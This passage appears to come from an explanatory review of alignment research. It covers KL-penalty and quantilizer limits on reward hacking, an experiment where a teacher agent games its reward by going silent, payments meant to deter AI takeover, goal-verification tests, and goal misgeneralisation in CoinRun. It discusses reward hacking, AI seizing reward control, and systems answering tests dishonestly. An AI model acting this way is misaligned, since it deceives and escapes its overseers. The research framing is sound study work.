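For KL penalties, premise 2 has a different basis. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X, and examines whether a small KL divergence from the base policy ensures that high U comes with high V. This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, and a light tail otherwise.

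Their first theorem covers any quantity with a heavy tail and a finite average. For every target M and every allowance ε, however small, some new distribution has an average above M and a KL divergence below ε from the original. The proof raises the total probability of outcomes above a high level t to c/t, for some constant c, so those outcomes contribute at least c to the average. As t increases, the policy produces them less often, and the divergence shrinks to zero.

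For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, which makes the average error 2. A new policy produces errors above one million once in 100,000 outputs instead of once in a trillion, and otherwise behaves as before. Errors that large average two million, so the average proxy reward rises by about 20. The KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.00015 nats. If the chance of an error above x were e^(−x) instead, the same method would need about 20 nats for the same gain.

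In the first case, only one output in 100,000 has changed, so the true utility can hardly have improved unless it also has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models trained with a reward for the finished text. When the error has a heavy tail and the true utility has a light tail, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely diverging from the base model and being no more useful than it.

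This complete failure of optimisation is called "catastrophic Goodhart", but it need not involve serious harm. It would be catastrophic in the ordinary sense if the few outputs with extreme scores were also extremely harmful. A small KL divergence doesn't prevent that, as the once-in-a-billion example showed.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies among others. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow without limit, in which case true utility might grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence near a fixed value, a common practice. A system trained this way can adjust the quality of its normal answers, the frequency of its reward hacking and the severity of each hack. Once the average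 reward is large, making the hacks more severe and the normal answers worse yields more reward than hacking less often.

They prove a similar result for a system that, much like a quantilizer, picks at random from all outputs with a proxy score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true utility returns to that of the base policy as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q could therefore lose all the benefit of selection, though its cap on hidden costs would still hold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently light tail, and true utility has no upper limit, average true utility keeps increasing as the threshold rises.

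To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, using a method from research on attacking language models. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the chat model, yet the policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

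This is reassuring about those two reward models, which are small by current standards. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Other sources of reward may have heavy tails, as financial returns do, so a trading agent rewarded for profit could have the problem. Its designers could cap the reward, but the agent would then have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

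*Take Goodhart Seriously* is more pessimistic, concluding that developers can't work out in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm. Nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, so nobody can measure the tail of the difference between that goal and the proxy. Measuring the proxy's own distribution, as Kwa and colleagues did, gives indirect evidence but can't rule out rare outputs that score moderately well but are very bad.

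### Risks that add up

Premise 3 is mostly arithmetic. The expected number of harmful actions is the average risk per action multiplied by the number of actions, whether or not the failures are independent. If failures come in clusters, the chance of at least one can be lower than if they were independent. For example, a system that fails only on one kind of input might work for years and then fail a thousand times in a day.

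Designers can work backwards from the total risk they will accept. Suppose they want at most a 1% chance of serious harm over a million actions and know nothing about the system's goal. With a 0.1-quantilizer, they would need a base policy that does serious harm no more than once in a billion actions.

The total divergence that a KL penalty allows depends on where developers apply the limit, and they commonly penalise each token separately. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, recommend looking at the total divergence instead, which is the expected sum of the divergences for all the tokens. An average of 0.04 nats per token comes to about 10 nats over 256 tokens and 400 nats over 10,000. A total of 10 nats is enough to turn an event that happens in one conversation out of 22,000 into a certainty.

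The premise matters less for harms that people can notice and reverse, because overseers who catch the first bad action can correct the system before it takes another. It applies fully to harms that nobody detects and to harms so severe that even one would be unacceptable.

### A base policy learned from examples

Designers usually trust people rather than a program, so the base policy is often a model trained to imitate people. But KL divergence doesn't behave like ordinary distance, so an agent can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the person, while the agent is far from the person. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. By the measure used to train imitators, the imitator is only 0.001 nats from the person. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the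 person, because it sometimes does what the person never would.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap is widest in new situations, because a careful imitator is uncertain there about what people would do. It therefore gives some probability to many actions that people would never take. A reward-seeking agent can then choose among those actions while diverging little from the imitator.

They prove a version of this for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how its demonstrators behave and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each hypothesis, the proof constructs a twin in which the demonstrators behave the same way until some event first happens, and then follow a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour until the event, so no earlier data can count against the twin. The twin starts with less weight only because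 its program is longer, since it must also describe the event, the reward and a search for a policy.

If the extra code takes Δ bits, the twin's weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times its partner's. After the event, an agent can therefore follow the twin's policy with about Δ bits of divergence over its remaining lifetime, even if no demonstrator would behave that way. This divergence can be small when the event and the reward are both simple to describe. If the only way to secure nearly maximal reward permanently is to seize control of the reward from humans, a KL limit looser than Δ would permit the seizure after the first simple event that the training data didn't contain.

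More data barely helps. As data accumulates, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the problem with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real system works like this ideal imitator, so an experiment tested for the same pattern in a language model. An agent was trained to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, generated the student's replies and served as the agent's base policy. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, and its architecture prevented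 it from exceeding this budget.

The agents, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, which usually made the student silent too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the divergence budget, but after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used little more of it. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

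Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent had moved further from human behaviour than one would expect from its 10-nat budget. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in about 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent in about 89%.

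The harm was mild and the reward was deliberately crude, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often KL penalties fail in commercial systems. It supports the theory's claim that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the claim that policies earning nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. Cohen and colleagues also point out that silence's high score isn't what makes it simple.

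Quantilizers face a similar problem. They cap the probability of each action at a fixed multiple of the probability the imitator gives it, but in an unfamiliar situation the imitator may give some probability to a disastrous action that no human would ever take.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. The imitator keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about its demonstrators, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. Suppose that under one hypothesis a driver at a strange junction would turn left 90% of the time and right 10%, and under another, left 30% and right 70%. The imitator then turns left with probability 30%, turns right with probability 10%, and asks a person what to do with the remaining 60%.

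With a suitable plausibility threshold, there is a high probability that the true description of the demonstrators remains among the hypotheses. When it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so a limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the demonstrators. If the demonstrators would never do something, an agent with a finite divergence from the imitator can't do it either. Requests for help also become rare. The cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the probability of a request can't stay above any fixed positive level forever.

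This deals with the unsafe-imitator part of premise 4, provided the true description is among the imitator's initial hypotheses. But nobody could compute such an imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. An ensemble of models might be a start, but where catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend one without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible hypotheses. People would also have to be available to answer questions, and someone must still show that the demonstrators never do the act in question.

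### Good results from a poor proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports bounded optimisation by showing that weakly optimising a proxy can improve on the uninformed policies a system starts with, such as randomly initialised neural networks. Under this "Goldilocks' Law", some proxy and some amount of optimisation give an improvement, however few bits of information the designers can provide about their preferences.

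When a system optimises very weakly, the change in true performance is roughly the amount of optimisation multiplied by the covariance between proxy value and true value across the starting policies. A proxy that is only slightly informative on average can therefore improve true performance, even if maximising it would be disastrous. This suggests that designers don't need a nearly perfect goal to get something useful from a system.

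The theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy exists. Designers would still have to show that theirs is informative about the policies the system starts from, and find an amount of optimisation that stops short of the harmful range. The result also concerns average performance, which could improve through many small gains even as rare disasters became more common. Finally, the starting policies are safe because they are incompetent. This is true of an untrained humanoid robot, which just falls over, but a language model trained on human text can already do a good deal of harm.

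*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* looks at the other extreme, where optimisation has no limit. It calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever harder drives the average human value of the outcome to its minimum, whatever the starting distribution and method of optimisation. The paper asks when such a proxy could pass a check of its similarity to human values, and considers three kinds of check:

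- The agent's values match human values in all but a fraction β of a finite number of states. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass as soon as the check allows one mismatch.
- In a continuous world, the two sets of values differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. A catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small α and β are, because it can have a narrow spike of high value at the worst state.
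- The agent values everything that people value but may weigh these things differently. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. How bad the outcome can be depends on which combinations are physically possible.

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist but don't give the probability that training will produce one. The paper acknowledges that the spiked proxy isn't very natural and that most natural proxies that pass a strict check should be well aligned. It recommends designs such as quantilizers because the worst results appear only in the limit of strong optimisation.

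A railway example shows how much a quantilizer could help. An agent controls two switches, each of which can send a train straight on or make it turn. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent assigns the same values except that it values the crash at 1, so a maximiser would cause a crash every time.

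Suppose instead that the base policy comes from human signallers who send both trains straight 90% of the time, make one turn 6% of the time and the other 3.9%, and cause a crash 0.1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer with the agent's values would send both trains straight 99% of the time and cause a crash 1% of the time. The average human value would rise from 0.87 to 0.89, far above the maximiser's. But crashes would be ten times as common, or about one a day at a junction with 100 such decisions daily. The agent's values are right for three of the four states, so only checking the fourth would reveal the problem.

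### Goals that make rebellion unattractive

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose limiting the goal itself. They recommend training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that each additional unit is worth less to them than the last. Such a system would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. They hope that a system with the wrong goal would then accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of attempting a risky rebellion.

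Their preferred utility function for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where a higher α means more risk aversion. Utility never exceeds 1, however much the system owns. Suppose it expects a rebellion to succeed with probability r and to leave it with nothing otherwise. If it cooperates, it expects people to honour the promised payment with probability p. Cooperation is more attractive when the payment exceeds

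(1/α) ln(p/(p − r))

provided that p is greater than r. With α = 0.01 per dollar, r = 0.50 and p = 0.51, a payment of $394 is enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral system that saw an even chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to know what the system wants the resources for. It also tolerates large errors in training. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment in the same example would be about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think a very capable system's work could easily cover. But if α is far too high, the system might prefer stealing a few dollars with near certainty to earning more with less certainty.

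Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that payments fail when p, the chance a system assigns to being paid, is no greater than r, the chance it assigns to taking over successfully. If a system thinks it has a 95% chance of taking over and only a 90% chance of being paid, no payment is large enough. A risk-averse system might also prefer to take over if that were the safest way to protect its wealth. Thornley and MacAskill therefore expect payments to work mainly on earlier, less powerful systems, which could reveal their own misalignment or help to align later ones.

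A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that this would prevent the failed early rebellions that could serve as a warning, leaving only rebellions that nobody can stop. The reply was that paying a system to provide convincing evidence of its misalignment would give a similar warning without the damage. When asked about quantilizers, one author said they were similar in spirit but that how to train one is an open problem.

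Risk aversion would reduce what overseers have to verify, but not eliminate it. They would need evidence that the system values resources in the intended way and considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. They would also need to know that it doesn't want something harmful that it can get cheaply without rebelling, since Thornley and MacAskill expect real systems to care about more than their wealth. The most important choices involve stakes far beyond anything in training. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether developers could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse in such unfamiliar situations, though he thought the chances were good enough to justify trying.

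## What it would mean to verify a goal

Verifying a system's goal means showing, to a stated standard, that the goal ranks the relevant options as the system's overseers would. The overseers therefore have to decide how closely the two rankings must agree and which options to compare. In the railway case, those options would have to include the crash.

### Three standards

The strictest standard is identical utility, where the agent gives every outcome the same number as the human does. This is stricter than necessary, because an agent that counts money in pennies makes the same choices as one that counts in pounds, even though their utility functions differ.

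A looser standard requires only identical optimal actions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues use it in *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) to define exact alignment between a human and a robot. Each has a reward function, which gives a number to every state of the world, and the robot tries to maximise its total reward over time. The two are exactly aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the human's.

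This standard suits a maximiser in a fixed environment, but it doesn't cover options below the top. Suppose the text generator with three answers ranks the good answer first, the hack second and the mediocre answer last. A maximiser with that ranking always gives the good answer. If the good answer became unavailable, it would always give the hack. A 0.5-quantilizer with the same ranking gives the hack 2% of the time even when all three answers are available, because it samples from its second choice as well as its first. Overseers therefore need to check more of the ranking for a bounded optimiser than for a maximiser.

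The third standard is approximate alignment. Brown and colleagues call a policy ε-aligned if, from every starting state, its expected total reward by the human's measure is within ε of the best achievable. Whether ε is small depends on the scale of the rewards, and a policy with a small average loss can still cause a rare disaster. If a disaster reduces total reward by 1 and the policy is otherwise optimal, an ε of 0.01 permits a disaster one time in a hundred.

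### Closeness over every option

An agent can meet the approximate standard without having exactly the human's goal. Let H(π) be the average value that the human gives to the results of policy π, and A(π) the average value that the agent gives them. Suppose these differ by at most ε for every available policy. Let π_H be the policy the human rates highest and π_A the one the agent rates highest. Then:

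1. H(π_H) ≤ A(π_H) + ε, because the two evaluations are close at π_H.
2. A(π_H) ≤ A(π_A), because the agent rates π_A highest.
3. A(π_A) ≤ H(π_A) + ε, because the two evaluations are close at π_A.

Together these give H(π_H) ≤ H(π_A) + 2ε, so the human loses at most 2ε by letting the agent choose. The loss can reach 2ε. If the human values two plans at 10 and 8 and the agent values both at 9, then ε is 1 and the agent may pick the plan the human values at 8, a loss of 2.

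Brown and colleagues prove a version for rewards that accumulate over time. They discount future rewards by a factor γ per step, so a reward two steps away counts for γ² of its value. If the human's and robot's rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, the robot is ε-aligned in every environment with those states and rewards. The tolerance shrinks as the agent looks further ahead, because small errors add up over more steps. With γ = 0.99, the rewards must agree to within 0.005 in every state for this result to guarantee a total loss of at most 1.

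The proof requires the two evaluations to be close at π_A, but testers usually don't know in advance which policy that will be. Suppose they compare the evaluations on a million plans and never find a difference above 0.01, but the agent overrates one untested plan by 5. Random testing would show that such plans are rare, but an agent that searches for its highest-rated plan may find one anyway. Agreement on tested cases limits the loss only if the agent's choice is among them, or if something else ensures that the evaluations stay close on the rest.

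A bound on optimisation can help here. On the railway, the agent and the people differ by 1 in how they value a crash, so over all policies ε is 1 and the theorem is useless. But a 0.1-quantilizer can't cause crashes more than 1% of the time, so over the policies open to it the two average values differ by at most 0.01. The three-line proof still applies, because a quantilizer follows the policy it ranks highest among those within its cap. It therefore loses at most 0.02 compared with a quantilizer that uses the people's values, and the actual loss is 0.009.

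Capping the agent's choices makes a given error in its goal less harmful on average, but overseers can calculate the average harm only if they know how often the base policy causes crashes.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The simplest way to learn an agent's goal would be to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000. Brown and colleagues recount that Ng and Russell found that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. One of them gives zero reward everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour.

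A robot that walks straight to a door may get a reward for arriving or a penalty for every step until it arrives. It takes the same route either way. But if someone locks the door and the robot can switch itself off, only the penalty gives it a reason to do so.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much remains unknown about the reward function even with unlimited data. If an observer knows the environment and sees all of an agent's optimal actions, a reward function that fits can be built from any choice of long-run value for each state. Each optimal action gets the average reward that exactly achieves that value, and every other action gets any average reward too low to achieve it. The observer therefore learns which actions are best but not how much worse the others are.

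An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its preferences than one that makes none. If it errs often when two options are nearly equal and seldom when they are far apart, its error rate shows how strongly it prefers one to the other. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons with this kind of noise identify the reward more precisely than perfect comparisons, which only show the order of preference. This result depends on the errors following the assumed pattern, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real human demonstrations rarely do.

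Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is only used to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but it can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for X and −1 for Y averages zero, and so does a reward of 100 for X and −100 for Y, so the two produce the same behaviour. If the probability of X rises to 60%, the averages become 0.2 and 20, and the two rewards can lead to different choices.

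Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the two environments, then some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives that action any chosen average reward in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as they do in this example. Data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity.

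All of these results assume a known link between an agent's goal and its behaviour. Without one, an observer can't separate what the agent wants from how well it pursues it. A chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win and failing, or may be losing on purpose. In general, an agent that always takes the best action for one goal behaves exactly like an agent that has the opposite goal and always takes the worst action for that goal.

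Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simpler explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goal. Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour therefore has to assume something about the agent's rationality and support that assumption with other evidence. The robot arm's selection code supplies that evidence, but a trained network has no equivalent.

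### Testing a single weight

Verification can be easier than inference, because the tester starts with a target and only has to check whether the agent matches it. Suppose a human values each option at its task gain minus 3 times its damage. An option written as (gain, damage) = (4,1) is then worth 1 to the human. The agent values gain the same way but multiplies damage by an unknown weight λ.

The tester asks two questions. The agent chooses (2,0) over (4,1), so 2 > 4 − λ and λ is above 2. It then chooses (5,1) over (1,0), so 5 − λ > 1 and λ is below 4. Both answers match the human's, but they show only that λ is between 2 and 4.

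An agent with λ = 2.5 passes. Offered a choice between (10,3) and (2,0), it takes (10,3), which it values at 2.5, but the human values that option at 1 and would prefer (2,0). The agent also values (100,39) at 2.5 and would choose it over (2,0), although it is worth −17 to the human. The error in the weight is the same in both cases, but its effect grows with the amount of damage.

Better questions would help, although repeating similar ones wouldn't. If the agent prefers (2,0) to (4.9,1), its weight is above 2.9, and if it prefers (4.1,1) to (1,0), its weight is below 3.1. If damage is at most 3, the agent's evaluations are then within 0.3 of the human's, so by the 2ε result it can lose at most 0.6. The tester needs only two questions, however narrow the interval, because she knows the correct weight is 3 and can place one question on each side of it. Someone who didn't know the correct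 weight would have to search for it, asking more questions for each extra digit of accuracy.

### Value Alignment Verification

Brown and colleagues extend this idea to many weights and to decisions made over time. They compare the result to a driving test, a short set of questions that a human could give to any robot. They assume the reward in each state is a weighted sum of k known features, such as the colour of the square a robot is on. The human and the robot share these features but may weight them differently.

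The test takes four steps to build:

1. Find the human's optimal policy.
2. For every state, and every pair of a best action and a worse one, work out how much of each feature the robot would accumulate by taking one or the other and following the human's policy afterwards.
3. Turn each pair into a requirement that the robot's weights score the best action strictly higher.
4. Remove any requirement that the others already imply.

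Each requirement rules out some of the possible weights, just as each question about damage ruled out part of the line. The remaining weights form a region called the aligned reward polytope. Any rational robot whose weights lie inside it is exactly aligned with the human. The strict inequality excludes the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, including the human's.

A robot outside the region may still be aligned. Suppose the human is indifferent between two best actions. A robot that always takes one of them does no harm, but it fails the exact test if it rates the other below an action the human considers worse. The test can therefore reject some acceptable robots, but it never passes a misaligned one as long as its assumptions hold.

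The amount of questioning depends on what the tester can ask the robot for.

| What the tester can query | Queries needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reward weights | 1 | Exact |
| The reward in chosen states | At most k | Exact |
| The long-run values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states an action can lead to | Exact |
| Preferences between courses of action | A number that grows logarithmically with the precision wanted | Exact if the questions confine the weights to the region |
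| Actions in chosen states | No finite number is enough | Never exact |

Actions are the weakest evidence because a misaligned robot can act correctly by chance. A robot that acts correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of giving 100 correct answers in a row. Brown and colleagues therefore offer three rules of thumb for choosing the states in which to query the robot's actions. One uses critical states, where the human's best action is much better than the average action. Another, based on machine teaching research, uses states along the courses of action that would best teach the human's reward to a learner. The third uses the states that produced the polytope's essential requirements. All three are designed never to fail an aligned robot, but they can pass a misaligned one.

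### Two queries for every environment

These tests cover one environment at a time. Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify ε-alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and human reward. For this, the tester must be able to build any test environment and see the robot's whole policy in it.

First, she rescales her reward so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. She then builds an environment where, in each state, the robot can either stay forever or gamble. The gamble sends it permanently to the best state with some probability, and otherwise to the worst.

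Suppose one state scores 0.7 and the tolerance is 0.05. In one test environment the gamble has a 65% chance of reaching the best state, so the robot should stay. In the other the chance is 75%, so the robot should gamble. If the robot does both, its rescaled reward for that state is between 0.65 and 0.75. Choosing correctly in every test shows that the robot's reward is close to the human's in every state, which the discounted version of the 2ε result requires.

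The test takes two queries, but each returns a complete policy, so with a million states the tester checks about two million choices. The tolerance also depends on the discount factor. A test built for γ = 0.9 guarantees a loss of at most ε at that value, but the bound is ten times looser for an agent with γ = 0.99. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that testers can verify a goal without visiting every environment if they can offer gambles in every state and get truthful choices.

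### How the tests performed

Brown and colleagues first tried the tests in gridworlds, small grids on which a robot moves one square at a time. In a gridworld representing an island, the human's reward was 50 for reaching a green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each square of water. Two preference questions were enough for an exact test. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more white squares, and the other that it would rather cross white squares than water.

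They then generated random grids of various sizes, with 50 random reward functions to produce misaligned robots. Asking for the weights or for preferences caught every misaligned robot. Among the tests that used only actions, the one based on machine teaching was nearly perfect. The test based on the polytope's requirements used fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The critical-states test used many redundant questions, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the number of reward features stayed the same.

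A second set of experiments used a driving simulator, where states and actions vary continuously and the human's reward is not written down, so the tester asks the human to choose between pairs of trajectories and then asks the robot some of the same questions. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one needed just six of the 100 questions put to the human. Collecting more than 50 human answers improved accuracy very little.

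With real human preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would get about half right, because the reward functions were chosen to be roughly balanced between aligned and misaligned. To decide which were aligned, the researchers generated an optimal trajectory for each reward function and judged whether it looked reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, because a reward function could look fine on that trajectory and go wrong in states the car seldom reaches. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about real people, and it repeats on a small scale the problem of judging a goal by ordinary behaviour.

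### What the tests assume

The exact tests assume that the robot's features are known, that it is rational, and that it answers honestly. None of these assumptions holds securely for a language model.

The test depends most on the assumption that the features are known. Suppose the agent in the damage example also values extra computing power, and none of the options in the test offers any. We could learn from its answers that its damage weight is between 2.9 and 3.1 and still not know how much damage it would do to get more computers. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be complex and learned by a neural network, that robots can sometimes detect when their features fail to explain a human's input, and that an approximate set of features may still give a useful test. Those answers are reasonable for a car, but a language model writes code, gives advice and runs errands, and nobody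 has a list of everything it might value.

The rationality assumption here is that an agent always takes an action it rates best. A language model normally samples its outputs, so it can give different answers to the same question, and those answers may not reflect a single ranking. A quantilizer is designed to sometimes take an action it rates below the best. When it does, it would fail a test based on actions even if its goal were exactly the human's, so testers would have to query its ranking directly.

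A system could recognise a test and dishonestly give the answers its testers want, so testers have reason to look for evidence besides its answers. The proofs don't cover this case, because they assume each answer is a fact about the robot's reward.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2024), in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, address features that always appear together in the data. In their example, a self-driving car learns from trips on which drivers always stopped for people crossing with dogs. At least four reward functions fit this behaviour: stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, and for any object, including a plastic bag. The intended one is stopping for pedestrians or dogs. A car that had learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs might hit a dog crossing alone.

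Their method explains the car's reward in a familiar scene, such as a pedestrian with two dogs, as a set of numbers showing how much each feature contributes. In the example, the combination contributes 0.5 and dogs alone only 0.15, so a human critic can see the problem before the car encounters a stray dog. If the critic rejects an explanation, the program provides one from another reward function that fits the data, and the critic says which is closer to the intended reasoning. The program then discards reward functions that conflict with this feedback.

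When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Mahmud and colleagues show that one correct explanation of the right kind is enough to recover it, because the explanation lists the weights. Ranking about seven random pairs of explanations instead removes 99% of the ambiguity. In five small test domains, the method improved predictions in unfamiliar states and usually led to safer routes.

The method reduces the need for varied training data, but the critic must still recognise correct reasoning, and the explanation must come from the reward function that controls the car. The program meets the second requirement by construction because it calculates its explanations from an explicit reward function. A language model's account of its own motives is not guaranteed to meet it, because that account is another output of the system being tested.

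### Whether there is a target to verify

Some critics doubt that there is anything definite to test against. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that human values don't define a unique, fixed target. People disagree, their own values conflict, and their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want. Their values also change over time, and widespread use of AI may change them too. A robot verified against a damage weight of 3 could make people more tolerant of damage, so that the next round of testing used a lower weight.

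Großmann also rejects judging alignment by outcomes. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system might have counted as aligned given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to serious harm, the system would count as misaligned under an outcome-based standard, although nothing about it had changed. He concludes that a testable standard needs a target fixed in advance.

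This is a good argument against claiming to have verified agreement with "human values", but overseers can choose a narrower goal to verify. Großmann accepts that people can specify targets for limited tasks, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. The owners of a warehouse robot could likewise list the kinds of damage that matter and agree on a weight for each. They would have to repeat the test if they changed the list, the weights or the robot.

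Disagreement doesn't always prevent this either. Suppose the people affected put the damage weight anywhere from 2.5 to 4. If an option is better than another at both 2.5 and 4, it is also better at every weight in between. So an agent whose weight is in that range will agree with them whenever they are unanimous. They all prefer (2,0) to (10,4), and so would the agent. They disagree about (2,0) and (10,3), so the test can't settle that choice and someone has to decide it another way.

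Großmann discusses one such way, a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. He considers it more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. This is much less of a difficulty for a warehouse with a single owner than for general-purpose assistants used by millions of people.

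Verifying a narrow target leaves the rest of the goal unverified. A warehouse robot with the right damage weights might still value something its owners never listed. If the robot can only move boxes, its owners may be able to rule out most of the ways this could matter. The same test would give far less assurance about a system that can also write software and spend money.

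## Testing and auditing models for hidden goals

The owners of a warehouse robot can test its damage weights because they know the robot has them. A trained network comes with no list of its goals, so people have to infer them from its behaviour, training data and internal activity, any of which can be misleading.

### Two goals that fit the same training

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place in each level, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding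 the enemies.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so success was consistent with either goal. This is goal misgeneralisation, as in the earlier example of the apple and the plate. If the agent had died or got stuck instead, it would have been a capability failure.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for telling the two failures apart. For the path τ that an agent takes in the new setting, they calculate two probabilities:

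- p_agt(τ) is the average probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward, taken over many possible rewards.
- p_dev(τ) is its average probability under policies that pursue nothing in particular.

If p_agt is larger on average but the agent earns little reward, it has misgeneralised its goal. In a small gridworld, the method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed both to a policy that walked to the goal's old position and to one that found its new position. A policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random got 6.7%. The method needs a list of possible rewards, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow.

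An agent's score on the intended task can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps of training. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, and a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

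Looking inside the original agent suggested a different goal from watching it play. The agent had two parts, a policy that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode, the estimates peaked when the agent was just left of the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

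Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when training levels had the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%, the agent could find it anywhere in new levels. In a maze with cheese as the reward, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

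Designers can only vary features that they have noticed occur together, and sometimes they don't know the right way to generalise either. In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When Langosco and colleagues gave the trained agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

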